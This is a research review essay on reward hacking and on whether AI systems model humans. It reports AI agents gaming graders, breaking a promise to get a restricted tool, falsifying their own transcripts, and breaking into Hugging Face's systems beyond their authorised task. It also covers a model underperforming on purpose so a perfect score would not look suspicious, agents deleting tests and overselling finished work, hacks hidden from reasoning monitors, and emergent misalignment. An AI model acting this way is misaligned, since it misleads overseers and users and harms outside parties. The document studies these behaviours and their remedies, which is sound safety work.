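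Written reasoning can also understate what a model is doing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports on two o3 checkpoints in tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. The checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at it in 39–42%. The paper also cites an Anthropic study of Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor on the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

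### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The better test is therefore to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, did this with synthetic document finetuning.

The researchers could have put the grader's preferences in the prompt, but models tend to recognise this as a test. In one transcript, a model followed the users' preference over the grader's because it thought the grader would reward that.

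They started with choices of coding style that have no right answer. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a one-line "comprehension" or with a loop:

```python
names = [user.name for user in users]     # comprehension

names = []                                # loop
for user in users:
    names.append(user.name)
```

The experiment then went as follows:

1. A language model wrote two sets of fictional documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. In one set, an automated grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops. In the other, the grader rewards loops while users prefer comprehensions.
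2. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set, using about 9,200 documents per copy.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each wrote comprehensions.
4. They subtracted one rate from the other.

If *G* is the grader, *D* is the opposing party and *f* is the style in question, the result is

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f),

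where R is the share of programs written in style *f*. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%. The gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A gap of zero would mean that neither party had more influence than the other, and a negative gap would mean that the model sided with users.

The documents described what each party wanted but never showed an AI acting on it, because the model might then have imitated that AI. The opposing party was also necessary. In an earlier version with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions to please them. This kind of inference is less of a problem when two parties are in direct conflict.

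Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. The grader-pleasing model, for example, favoured the grader over users by 81 points. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers think this model had learned its preference only weakly and that the model they started from already leaned towards the grader.

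### What happened to o3 during training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, testing three style choices and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. They measured the gaps on 14 sets of coding tasks.

They averaged the results using log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), because a style that already appears in 95% of programs has little room to become more common. On this scale, a rise from 95% to 98% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 72%.

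The average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party it was paired against. In pairings without the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, the gap barely changed. The grader's growing advantage was clear on short Python tasks and on a test involving a broken promise, but weaker and less certain on two of the other main sets of tasks.

The flat pairings suggest that o3 hadn't simply become more obedient to every party it read about. They don't rule out that the late checkpoint absorbed the documents better. If o3 favoured the grader from the start and had no preference between the other parties, better absorption could widen the grader's gap while leaving the others near zero. In separate checks, the researchers concluded that neither better absorption nor longer reasoning adequately explained the results.

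They then replaced coding style with honesty. In the broken-promise test, the model needs a restricted tool to complete a coding task. A supervisor will grant it the access it needs only if it promises never to use that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
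|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion barely changed its behaviour. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it much more honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify records, also showed a large gap late in training and a small one early on.

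The conflict is explicit in one chain of thought from the late checkpoint. The model recalls that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure, and it considers admitting that it can't finish the task. Then it predicts the grader's response: "The grader runs unit tests; they will fail; so the grader would mark fail." It makes the promise, uses the tool anyway, and doesn't tell the user. The researchers chose this transcript because it was striking, so it may not be typical.

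In this case, the victim is a person, although the model's motive comes from software. To get the tool this way, the model has to know that the supervisor will grant access in return for a promise. It doesn't need to understand the supervisor in detail, but it does need some idea of what a promise does.

### What happened after training on hacks

Redwood Research supplied two more models it had trained with RL on coding tasks. The graders accepted any solution that passed the unit tests, and both models learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared each model with its original version.

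For comprehensions and loops on short Python tasks, the gap in favour of the grader, averaged over the three opposing parties, rose from 33 to 86 points for the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It rose only from 2 to 15 points for the model based on Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently formed the impression that the gpt-oss model had absorbed its training more strongly.

The documents never mentioned editing tests, and the models hadn't been trained to care about comprehensions. So training on hacks appears to have taught at least the gpt-oss model something broader than specific hacks. The model became much more willing to do whatever it believed the grader preferred, even on something as minor as coding style.

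### How far the results apply

None of the o3 checkpoints in the metagaming, toy or belief-changing experiments had received safety training. These experiments show what capabilities-focused RL did to one model, but OpenAI trained o3 further before releasing it.

Safety training had mixed effects on metagaming. In the test that tempted the model to falsify records, the share of samples with metagaming fell from 54.9% at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released version, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. But on an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Where metagaming fell sharply, OpenAI's researchers couldn't tell whether the model had begun acting well for better reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. METR's examples of hacking came from the released o3, so safety training evidently hadn't stopped it from hacking.

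The belief-changing experiments also mostly used short tasks, and the evidence of change over time came from only one RL run. Each reported rate came from a single round of document training. When the researchers repeated one setup five times with a smaller model, the rates varied by only 4 to 6 points, but the five sets of documents overlapped heavily. That variation is still small compared with the 78-point gap at o3's late checkpoint.

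### A model of a machine or a model of an examiner?

These results have two plausible readings. RL might give the AI a model of an automated grader that has little to do with people, or the AI might understand its grader by reusing what it learned from human text about teachers, examiners and bosses.

Several findings favour the view that models represent the grader separately from people. The grader in the documents was an automated process, and late o3 checkpoints often followed it against the wishes of users and company leaders. If the model had mainly been learning to please people, users and company leaders should have gained influence too. Redwood's models had only unit tests and no human judge during their hacking training, yet they became more sensitive to the grader.

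But some evidence suggests that the model has a human examiner in mind. In the toy environment, the model followed a field called "grade" and ignored one called "cost", a distinction it probably learned from the way people use those words. When it dismissed human review as a bluff, it relied on ideas about what people intend and how much effort they will make.

The fictional documents also described the grader in rather human terms. In one, graders "treat consistent comprehension usage as a strong signal of Python expertise", a judgment that a script counting passing tests doesn't make. A model trained on such documents may well learn to represent the grader as something like a strict senior programmer, even if the documents call it automated.

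Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An automatic grader would presumably have given the better solution full marks, but the model was trying to avoid the attention of somebody who might look at the result. This is much closer to the behaviour that Kumar and Garrabrant feared than anything METR saw o3 do.

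These readings are compatible. A model could get its basic idea of an examiner from human text, and RL could then teach it to give that examiner more weight and to expect a script instead of a person. This combination seems most likely, but the experiments can't confirm it, because every o3 checkpoint had the same pretraining.

Researchers could learn more by repeating the document experiment with an automated grader on one side and a panel of human graders on the other. If o3 followed the automated grader much more often, that would suggest RL had taught it about machines in particular. If it showed no preference between the two but followed both over users, it would seem to have a general idea of a grader, whether human or machine.

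*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) offers a useful method for studying the human side of this comparison. The user makes a request while claiming to be one of the model's graders. A second model then reads the first model's reasoning and records separately whether it mentions the grader, whether it treats the grader as a reason to answer, and whether it suspects a test. Researchers could make the same request on behalf of an automated grader and see whether the reasons change.

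Looking inside the model could provide more direct evidence. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic identified an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, and suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Researchers could check whether the same representation is active when the model reads about a human examiner. If suppressing it also changed how the model behaved towards human examiners, the model would probably be representing graders and human examiners in partly the same way.

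## How harmful does the cheating become, and do the worst forms involve people?

The cheating has already led to serious harm. In July 2026, AI agents trying to pass a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents relied mainly on knowledge of software and seldom tried to deceive people. Knowledge of people seems to matter more when a model that has learned to cheat starts misbehaving in other ways, though learning to cheat doesn't always lead to this.

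### The Hugging Face break-in

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. An agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure the most its models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. This fits the pattern on coding benchmarks, where models often start looking for a way around a task once they stop making progress honestly.

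The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other. About 1,200 agents had found a way to leave messages in a shared internal system, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and most of the rest were copies of the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

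Hugging Face was the main victim. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. In a statement first published on July 21, OpenAI (2026) reports that the agents accessed four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more in other evaluations. The agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data wasn't affected.

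The incident happened under unusual conditions. In later tests, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. But the problem isn't unique to OpenAI. *It's Just a Small Weapon* mentions a Claude model that kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated.

### What were the agents after?

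Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents worked out how to derive the correct flag for any task. Submitting it would have earned full marks, but some agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated to get the flag. The agents spent days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have, and their efforts led to the attack on Hugging Face.

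OpenAI's July statement gave a simpler explanation, that the agents broke in to steal test solutions. METR concluded that they mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 attackers who joined during the busiest hour, and each attacker could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
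| Find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore opportunistically | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

About 60% of these agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30% by solutions or records. METR didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, and it warns that the two motives are hard to separate. For example, an agent might look for records of earlier attempts to see how the scorer had graded them.

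OpenAI's August account still describes looking up solutions as a primary driver, but adds that agents kept attacking because of what they believed about the grader. OpenAI's remaining disagreement with METR is mostly about emphasis. METR's reading seems more likely, because many agents already had the flag and were confident that their task had no legitimate solution to steal.

The behaviour may have grown out of ordinary reward hacking. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that complex cheating had become more common, including searches for hidden files and evaluation code. Training then reinforced the cheating. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package broke into the testing interface, copied the original, and received a high reward. METR didn't investigate the training, so OpenAI is the only source for these findings.

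None of the reasons in the table involves harming or influencing a person. Like the late o3 checkpoints, these agents seem to have been thinking mostly about a grader, and they might have learned more about the grader from Hugging Face.

### Did the agents use what they knew about people?

The agents put a lot of work into deceiving the scorer. At least 20% of those in METR's dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain some falsified output. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests. Whenever agents explained why they wanted to alter their transcripts, they said they wanted to fool the automated scorer.

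This still required some idea of a reader, though the agents expected that reader to be a language model rather than a person. They were predicting what it would find suspicious when it looked through their transcripts for the first appearance of the flag and judged whether they had obtained it honestly.

METR also searched the transcripts for attempts to avoid detection by people and found only rare, fairly weak examples. One agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code in harmless-sounding terms. Another, which had several stolen credentials, requested access to a dataset using the one whose account looked most established, since that request was more likely to be approved. The second agent was predicting how a stranger would judge an account, the kind of knowledge Kumar and Garrabrant worried about.

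The agents passed up a better opportunity to manipulate someone. One realised it could send email from a system the group had taken over, and it considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access. It wasn't sure this was appropriate, so it asked the other agents. One objected that this would be social engineering, which means tricking people to get into a system, and the first agent dropped the idea. Here, knowledge of people gave the agents a reason to hold back.

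That kind of restraint was rare. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Most joined in anyway. A few refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

METR may have missed some deception. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions.

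Human text also influenced the attack less directly. The agents' false belief about the scorer came from a human-written paper. Without it, they might have submitted their flags on the first day and never attacked Hugging Face. They also looked for credentials that people had left exposed online, which makes sense only if one expects people to make such mistakes.

The agents' dealings with each other were surprisingly social. Some experiments could ruin an agent's chance of passing its own task, so agents recruited volunteers from among those with little to lose. When one volunteer hesitated, another agent urged it to honour its commitment, and the volunteer reasoned that "continuity and fairness says go". Language models learn about fairness and commitment from human text, although these agents were applying the ideas to other AI systems. OpenAI explains the cooperation differently. It had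 trained its models to work in teams on some tasks, and it believes that this habit carried over to tasks they were supposed to do alone.

The incident therefore can't show that an AI without a model of humans would have done the same thing. GenProg, which has no model of humans, reopened a security hole, but nobody has seen a system like it plan a break-in at another company. The incident does show that an AI can do serious damage while paying little attention to the people it harms.

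### Telling users that the work is finished

People are more directly involved when a coding agent reports on its own work. Zhang, at the research organisation Transluce, measured two kinds of misconduct in 8,600 real coding sessions. An agent "oversells" when it makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is. It "evades monitoring" when it weakens a review process without the user's permission, for example by turning off a test.

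A language model judged each session using a detailed rubric. It counted a case as severe if the misconduct was blatant and persistent or had significant consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight to users. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and from Transluce's own work, and the results differed greatly between the two sources.

| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
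|---|---|---|
| Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

The often-quoted figure of about 2% therefore applies only to SWE-chat. Across both datasets, severe overselling occurred in about 1% of sessions. The gap between the datasets could reflect different users, tasks or models. Zhang warns against comparing models because each one worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

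AI now writes so much code that even 1% would be a lot of misleading reports. In some of the severe cases, agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. The agent that deleted a test it couldn't get to pass noted the deletion in its reasoning, but in its report to the user it left the deletion out and wrote "Integration Tests Converted" next to a green tick.

An agent could learn to falsely report success without thinking about the user. If graders give higher scores to cheerful reports of success, training will make such reports more common whether or not they are true. The simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object learned to mislead people in much the same way.

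Researchers could test whether an agent uses a model of the user by giving it the same half-finished task on behalf of an experienced programmer who plans to run every test and a beginner who can't read code. If the agent oversold its work mainly to the beginner, it would be using a model of what the user can check, whereas a general habit would explain overselling equally to both. Zhang's study wasn't designed to test this.

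### Does hiding a hack require an idea of the reader?

A model can also hide a hack by leaving it out of its written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model about a small run that trained a model's written reasoning directly. Over the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less common, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

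A score that favours silence is enough to produce this increase in silent hacks. The odds that a hack was silent rose from 0.112/0.888, or about 0.13, at the start of the run to 0.364/0.636, or about 0.57, at the end, a 4.5-fold increase. In the simple reweighting model used earlier for hacks that spread through training, a small advantage of 1.5% per round for silent hacks would produce roughly this increase over 100 rounds, because 1.015¹⁰⁰ is about 4.4. This could happen without the AI having any information that someone was reading. Selection alone also led Ofria's digital organisms to hide their behaviour by stopping copying themselves whenever they were being tested.

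The model seems to have stopped mentioning hacks because of the direct pressure on its reasoning. In a comparable run where its reasoning was hidden during scoring, it kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The model may still have had some idea of a reader, since a model that did would probably respond to the pressure in the same way.

Training a model to be good can also make its hacks harder to spot. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger trained a small open model to follow written principles, including never gaming an evaluation, and then trained it on coding tasks that rewarded hacking. On a set of impossible bug-fixing tasks, AI monitors caught a smaller share of its hacks than they did for a model without the principles. The researchers think this is because it hacked on tasks where cheating is harder to recognise. It might have been avoiding detection,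 or it might only have learned to avoid the most obvious kinds of cheating.

### When does cheating spread to other misconduct?

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated ways, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues described it in 2025, after they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model began to praise tyrants and give dangerous advice in conversations that weren't about code.

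In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward hacking has the same effect. They wrote more than a thousand examples of an assistant cheating on small, harmless tasks. In each, the prompt explained how the answer would be scored, and the assistant exploited the scoring method. One task was to write a thank-you note, which earned points for words like "grateful". Some tasks involved simple programming, but most didn't.

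Taylor and colleagues finetuned four models on written examples of cheating, and the models went on to cheat in new settings. When they could choose their grader, they tended to pick one who knew less, which suggests that they had some idea of what a grader might miss. Beyond cheating, GPT-4.1 wrote fantasies about ruling as a dictator, encouraged a user to poison her husband, and tried to avoid being shut down. Taylor and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, partly because the models copied examples instead of discovering hacks through reinforcement learning.

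Later that year, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues ran a more realistic experiment at Anthropic. They taught a model about possible hacks, then used RL to train it on coding tasks taken from Anthropic's real training. Rogero recounts that learning to hack sharply increased other misconduct, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. RL from human feedback made the model behave well in casual chats, but the misconduct persisted on more complex tasks.

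Other experiments have found that hacking spreads much less to other misconduct. In a coding experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on tasks that rewarded hacking. Its hacking rate on a set of impossible programming tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Versions already trained to follow principles also learned to hack, even when about a quarter of the new training still rewarded following the principles. But the kind of extreme misconduct that Betley and colleagues described stayed near zero in every version.

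The models also showed smaller side effects. They took harmful actions slightly more often in a test where they worked as agents in an invented company. One version also lied more on an honesty test, but ordinary training on bug fixes had the same effect, so hacking may not have been the cause.

In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the model for answering harmful requests that they had rewritten as mathematics problems. The share of these requests that received a seriously harmful answer rose from 8% to 82% after 60 training steps for the ordinary model. The versions with principles were at 60% by that point and had almost caught up after 120 steps. In 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that their rules didn't apply, such as that a shiv was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

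The coding result matches the title of a study by Yudelson, Ivanov and Greenblatt (2026), *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment in an RL-only setting*. Khursheed and colleagues used some of the same training tasks, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

The difference may come from how the models learned to cheat. Taylor's models imitated written examples, and Anthropic's model was told about hacks before its RL began, whereas gpt-oss-20b learned from RL alone. Written accounts of cheating might lead a model to see itself as a cheater, while RL alone might teach it only which actions are rewarded. But the models also differed in size and earlier training, and nobody has yet varied only the method of learning.

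RL alone can still produce a milder form of generalization. Redwood's models, which learned to edit test files through RL, also became more willing to follow a grader's preferences about coding style.

### Why does permission change what a model learns?

Inoculation prompting provides evidence that human text matters. Developers tell a model during training that a bad behaviour is allowed, or even ask for it, then use the model without that instruction. In the Anthropic experiment, telling the model in the prompt that hacking was acceptable reduced the other misconduct by 75–90%, even though the model still hacked in more than 99% of attempts.

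Betley and colleagues had seen something similar when they changed their training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model still learned to write insecure code, but without the wider misconduct.

One explanation is that a model learns from what a behaviour suggests about the person doing it, as well as from the behaviour itself. In human writing, people who secretly cheat are often dishonest in other ways, so a model rewarded for secret cheating may become more like them. People who find loopholes because someone asked them to are just doing their job, so a model with permission to cheat would draw on different associations from that writing.

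Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler explanation in *Inoculation Prompting*. They finetuned models on four sets of examples that each combined a useful skill with a bad habit. One set had solutions to programming problems that were written to pass particular tests, and another had answers to mathematics problems that always agreed with the user's guess. When the training prompts asked for the bad habit, the models learned less of it and still learned most of the skill. Unrelated changes to the prompts had much less effect.

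Wichers and colleagues suggest that a model learns little from an example if the prompt already makes it behave as the example shows. For a simple choice between hacking and not hacking, training on an example of a hack raises the log-odds of hacking by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's current probability of hacking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model hacks 2% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 90% of the time when asked to. The increase is then proportional to 0.98 with the ordinary prompt and 0.10 with the request, so asking for the hack makes the increase about nine-tenths smaller.

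Their results mostly fit this account. Prompts that made the original model hack more often tended to work better as inoculation, though the relationship was noisy. But some prompts worked on a model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, even though they didn't make it hack. Wichers and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor grasp of instructions, but it is hard to see how those prompts could have reduced the pressure to learn hacking.

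The two explanations can both be true. Reduced pressure would explain why a model learns less from a hack that someone asked for, but not why a model that learns to cheat on code would start telling people to poison their husbands. Something has to connect the two behaviours, and text about people is the most obvious place for a model to have learned the connection.

The documents in *Shallow Beliefs* presented reward hacking as acceptable, which should have prevented the wider misconduct if meaning were all that mattered. They didn't prevent it, which is a problem for the simplest version of the explanation based on meaning. Perhaps a model has to see the permission while it is hacking, or perhaps the documents changed what the model said about hacking but not the associations that guided its behaviour.

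Inoculation prompting also has practical limits. Developers have to know in advance which bad behaviour to mention. Wichers and colleagues found that the effect sometimes weakened with longer training, and that inoculated models sometimes became more willing to help with harmful requests. Rogero also points to *Conditional Misalignment* (Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), which argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment "behind contextual triggers". Such a model can behave well in ordinary tests and badly when a prompt contains the trigger. A plausible trigger for an inoculated model would be a prompt that resembles the permission it saw in training.

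To help separate the two explanations, researchers could find two prompts that make a model hack equally often, one that permits hacking and one that forbids it but makes it tempting. They would then train one copy of the model with each prompt, rewarding the same hacks, and test both for other misconduct. The copies should behave about equally badly if pressure matters, but the copy that broke a rule should behave worse if meaning matters. The second result would also support part of Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about the worst outcomes, since the extra misconduct would come from what the model had learned about people.

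## What would be gained and lost by keeping human models out?

An AI system that knew little about people would probably be worse at manipulating them, and its attempts might be easier to spot. It could still learn to cheat on tests, though. Its developers would lose some of the methods that now reduce cheating, because those methods work only if a system understands what people want.

### The argument against avoidance

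A critic of human-model avoidance could argue as follows:

1. An AI system can learn to cheat on tests without a model of humans.
2. Cheating on tests can cause serious harm.
3. Avoiding human models would therefore leave a major hazard in place.
4. Better objectives and better checks reduce this hazard whether or not the system models people.
5. Researchers should therefore work on objectives and checks instead of avoidance.

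The first two premises are true, but the evidence for them comes from different systems. GenProg cheated without a model of humans, whereas the serious harm at Hugging Face came from agents that had learned from human text.

The third step therefore needs a system that is both very capable and ignorant of people, and nobody has built one. Such a system could probably do serious damage, because the Hugging Face agents relied mainly on what they knew about software. This prediction could be wrong if a system has to learn from people to become that capable.

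The last step of the critic's argument is weaker. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to make manipulation less likely and audits more informative, and a measure that does this can be worthwhile even if it doesn't reduce test cheating. The critic also has to show that extra work on checks would reduce risk more than extra work on avoiding human models. Developers already have a commercial reason to repair their graders, since a model that cheats in training learns less. Few have a commercial reason to study how to avoid human models, so a small amount of work on it might still help a lot.

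The fourth premise is the one that researchers have tested most directly.

### Remedies that need no knowledge of people

Developers can change a test environment so that cheating is impossible or earns no reward. Thaman tried four such changes, separately and together, on multi-step tasks that a model could complete without cheating.

| Change | What it involved | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Files and grading arranged as in many public benchmarks | 6.5% |
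| Randomised outputs | New file names, or a random code that had to appear in later results | 5.2% |
| Step verification | Checks on the intermediate steps as well as the final result | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | No access to files that might reveal the answer | 4.1% |
| Hardened boundaries | Strict output formats and protected grading files | 3.8% |
| All four | | 0.8% |

If each change had cut cheating by the same proportion with or without the others, the four together would have reduced it from 6.5% to about 1.3% (6.5 × 0.63 × 0.80 × 0.58 × 0.68). The actual figure was lower, perhaps because a model often turns to another shortcut when one is blocked. The models also completed about as many tasks, 82.8% compared with 83.2% before, but honest performance suffered when Zhong and colleagues hid the tests.

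None of these changes requires the model to know anything about people. The developers need that knowledge to anticipate how a system might cheat, but keeping human models out restricts only what the AI knows.

Sealing an environment against reward hacking takes a lot of work. *sudo L7* (2026), a coding benchmark, lists safeguards against many separate ways to cheat. The scoring guide enters the test environment only after the agent has finished. The software shuts down any program the agent leaves running, and it takes the grade directly from the grader rather than from a file the agent could have changed. The grader is a language model, so the software also neutralises any output that imitates the grader's instructions.

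Developers can search for loopholes before training begins. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes telling an agent to cheat in the training environments. The agent found many ways to do so that the developers hadn't seen in training and that their clean-up had missed. They kept repairing the environments until the agent could no longer find a way to cheat in any of them. A more capable model might still find ways that this agent missed.

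In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen team reports that sealing the coding environment didn't stop models from retrieving known solutions. The team removed later changes from each project's history and cut off the network where a task didn't need it. After that, attempts that involved tampering with the tests or the grading software passed less often than average. But attempts in which the model retrieved part of a known solution still passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so training would have continued to favour retrieval.

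The team added a monitor that recorded each attempt's commands, network connections and file edits, checked them against a list of suspicious patterns, and reduced the reward when any matched. The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with no suspicious behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passes with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
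| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Someone who looked only at the pass rate would have preferred the model trained without the monitor, even though it solved far fewer tasks honestly. But the same monitor both shaped the other model's training and judged which passes were honest. If that model learned cheats the monitor missed, they would count as honest passes.

An AI reviewer also reads samples of the model's work and adds new patterns to the monitor's list. The reviewer has to understand what honest debugging looks like, so the arrangement uses some knowledge of human intent, but the model in training doesn't need to have that knowledge.

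Hidden tests are cheaper than monitoring. On problems with clear instructions, Gabor and colleagues found no outright hack that passed all the hidden tests, and they suggest using such tests as a first filter before paying for an AI judge. Some incomplete solutions that relied on rough rules did pass them. They also saw models cheat and still fail the visible tests, so a study that examines only passing programs will miss some attempts to cheat.

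### Remedies that depend on understanding intent

Developers can also ask a model not to cheat, but this helps only if the model understands the request. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested two ways of asking.

One way the researchers tried to reduce cheating was to give models a way out of tasks they couldn't do honestly. In the data entry setting, they told models to skip any task they couldn't solve. The rate of invented answers fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, for which it fell to 7%. This worked less well on coding problems with a faulty test. Across the three settings with impossible tasks, it greatly reduced cheating by OpenAI and xAI models but had little effect on the others, some of which cheated slightly more.

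The other instruction forbade the exploit the researchers were measuring, such as special-casing the tests. This reduced cheating in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already cheated rarely. Cheating fell almost to zero in the sales setting, but much less on coding problems. The researchers expect such instructions to help less in real use, because developers won't know every exploit in advance.

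Results from other experiments are just as uneven. In one of Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the strict prompt almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On another set of tasks, letting models stop and ask for human help cut o3's cheating rate from 49% to 12%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's much less. According to *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, an instruction against hacking reduced that model's cheating on impossible coding problems from 37.5% to 20.0%. METR's reminders to o3 made almost no difference.

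On coding tasks, sealing off the tests and monitoring the model seem more dependable than asking it not to cheat. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because some experiments used impossible tasks and others used tasks with honest solutions. But the pattern suggests that keeping human models out would lose relatively little protection against simple test cheating, if developers could secure the tests.

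These instructions would be hard to replace with a reward because, unlike an instruction, a reward that depends only on passing can't distinguish a dishonest pass from an honest one. In the earlier worked example, honest attempts passed 10% of the time and hacks passed 90% of the time. If a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and giving up earns 0.5, a system that compares average rewards would give up rather than work honestly, but it would still choose hacking over giving up. To make giving up better than hacking, developers would have to set its reward above 0.9, and then the system would also abandon any task it could solve honestly less than 90% of the time.

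Inoculation prompting would probably be lost as well, at least if it works because a model understands permission. But a system that had learned little about people might need it less. The spread from cheating on code to giving dangerous advice seems to draw on associations from human text, many of which this system would lack.

### Could a separate judge supply the understanding?

Developers might build the system that does the task without a model of humans and put the knowledge of what people intend in another system. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of this for an ordinary language model. The model's code runs in a separate environment for grading, and if it passes, an AI judge checks it for reward hacking. Code that the judge considers a successful hack receives no reward.

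This arrangement would weaken the separation over time. Each verdict from the judge contains a little information about what people consider acceptable, and RL can involve millions of verdicts. Training would also favour any cheat that the judge tended to miss. The system might never form an explicit idea of a human reader, but its output would become more likely to get past a judge that imitates one.

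AI monitors can already be fooled. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop a database tool from using two outdated settings, but an altered test required the old behaviour. The model kept the old behaviour, saying this preserved "backward compatibility", and the AI monitor accepted the explanation. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

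Agreement between judges doesn't solve this problem, because two judges trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. In *BAITBENCH*, two AI judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, but each matched only 19 of 25 clear human labels. That small sample was a check on difficult judgements, so it doesn't estimate overall accuracy.

A simple rule about actions avoids some of these judgements. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any prohibited change to a test as reward hacking, whatever the result. A program could enforce this rule without understanding anyone's intentions. But the rule also flags agents that edited a test and still produced a correct solution.

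### The difficulty of writing everything down

If a system can't work out what people mean, people have to specify the task completely. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged in *Thoughts on Human Models* that explicit specifications are fragile, because they usually omit something people care about. They also saw no obvious way to automatically turn a vague task into a correct specification without modelling humans.

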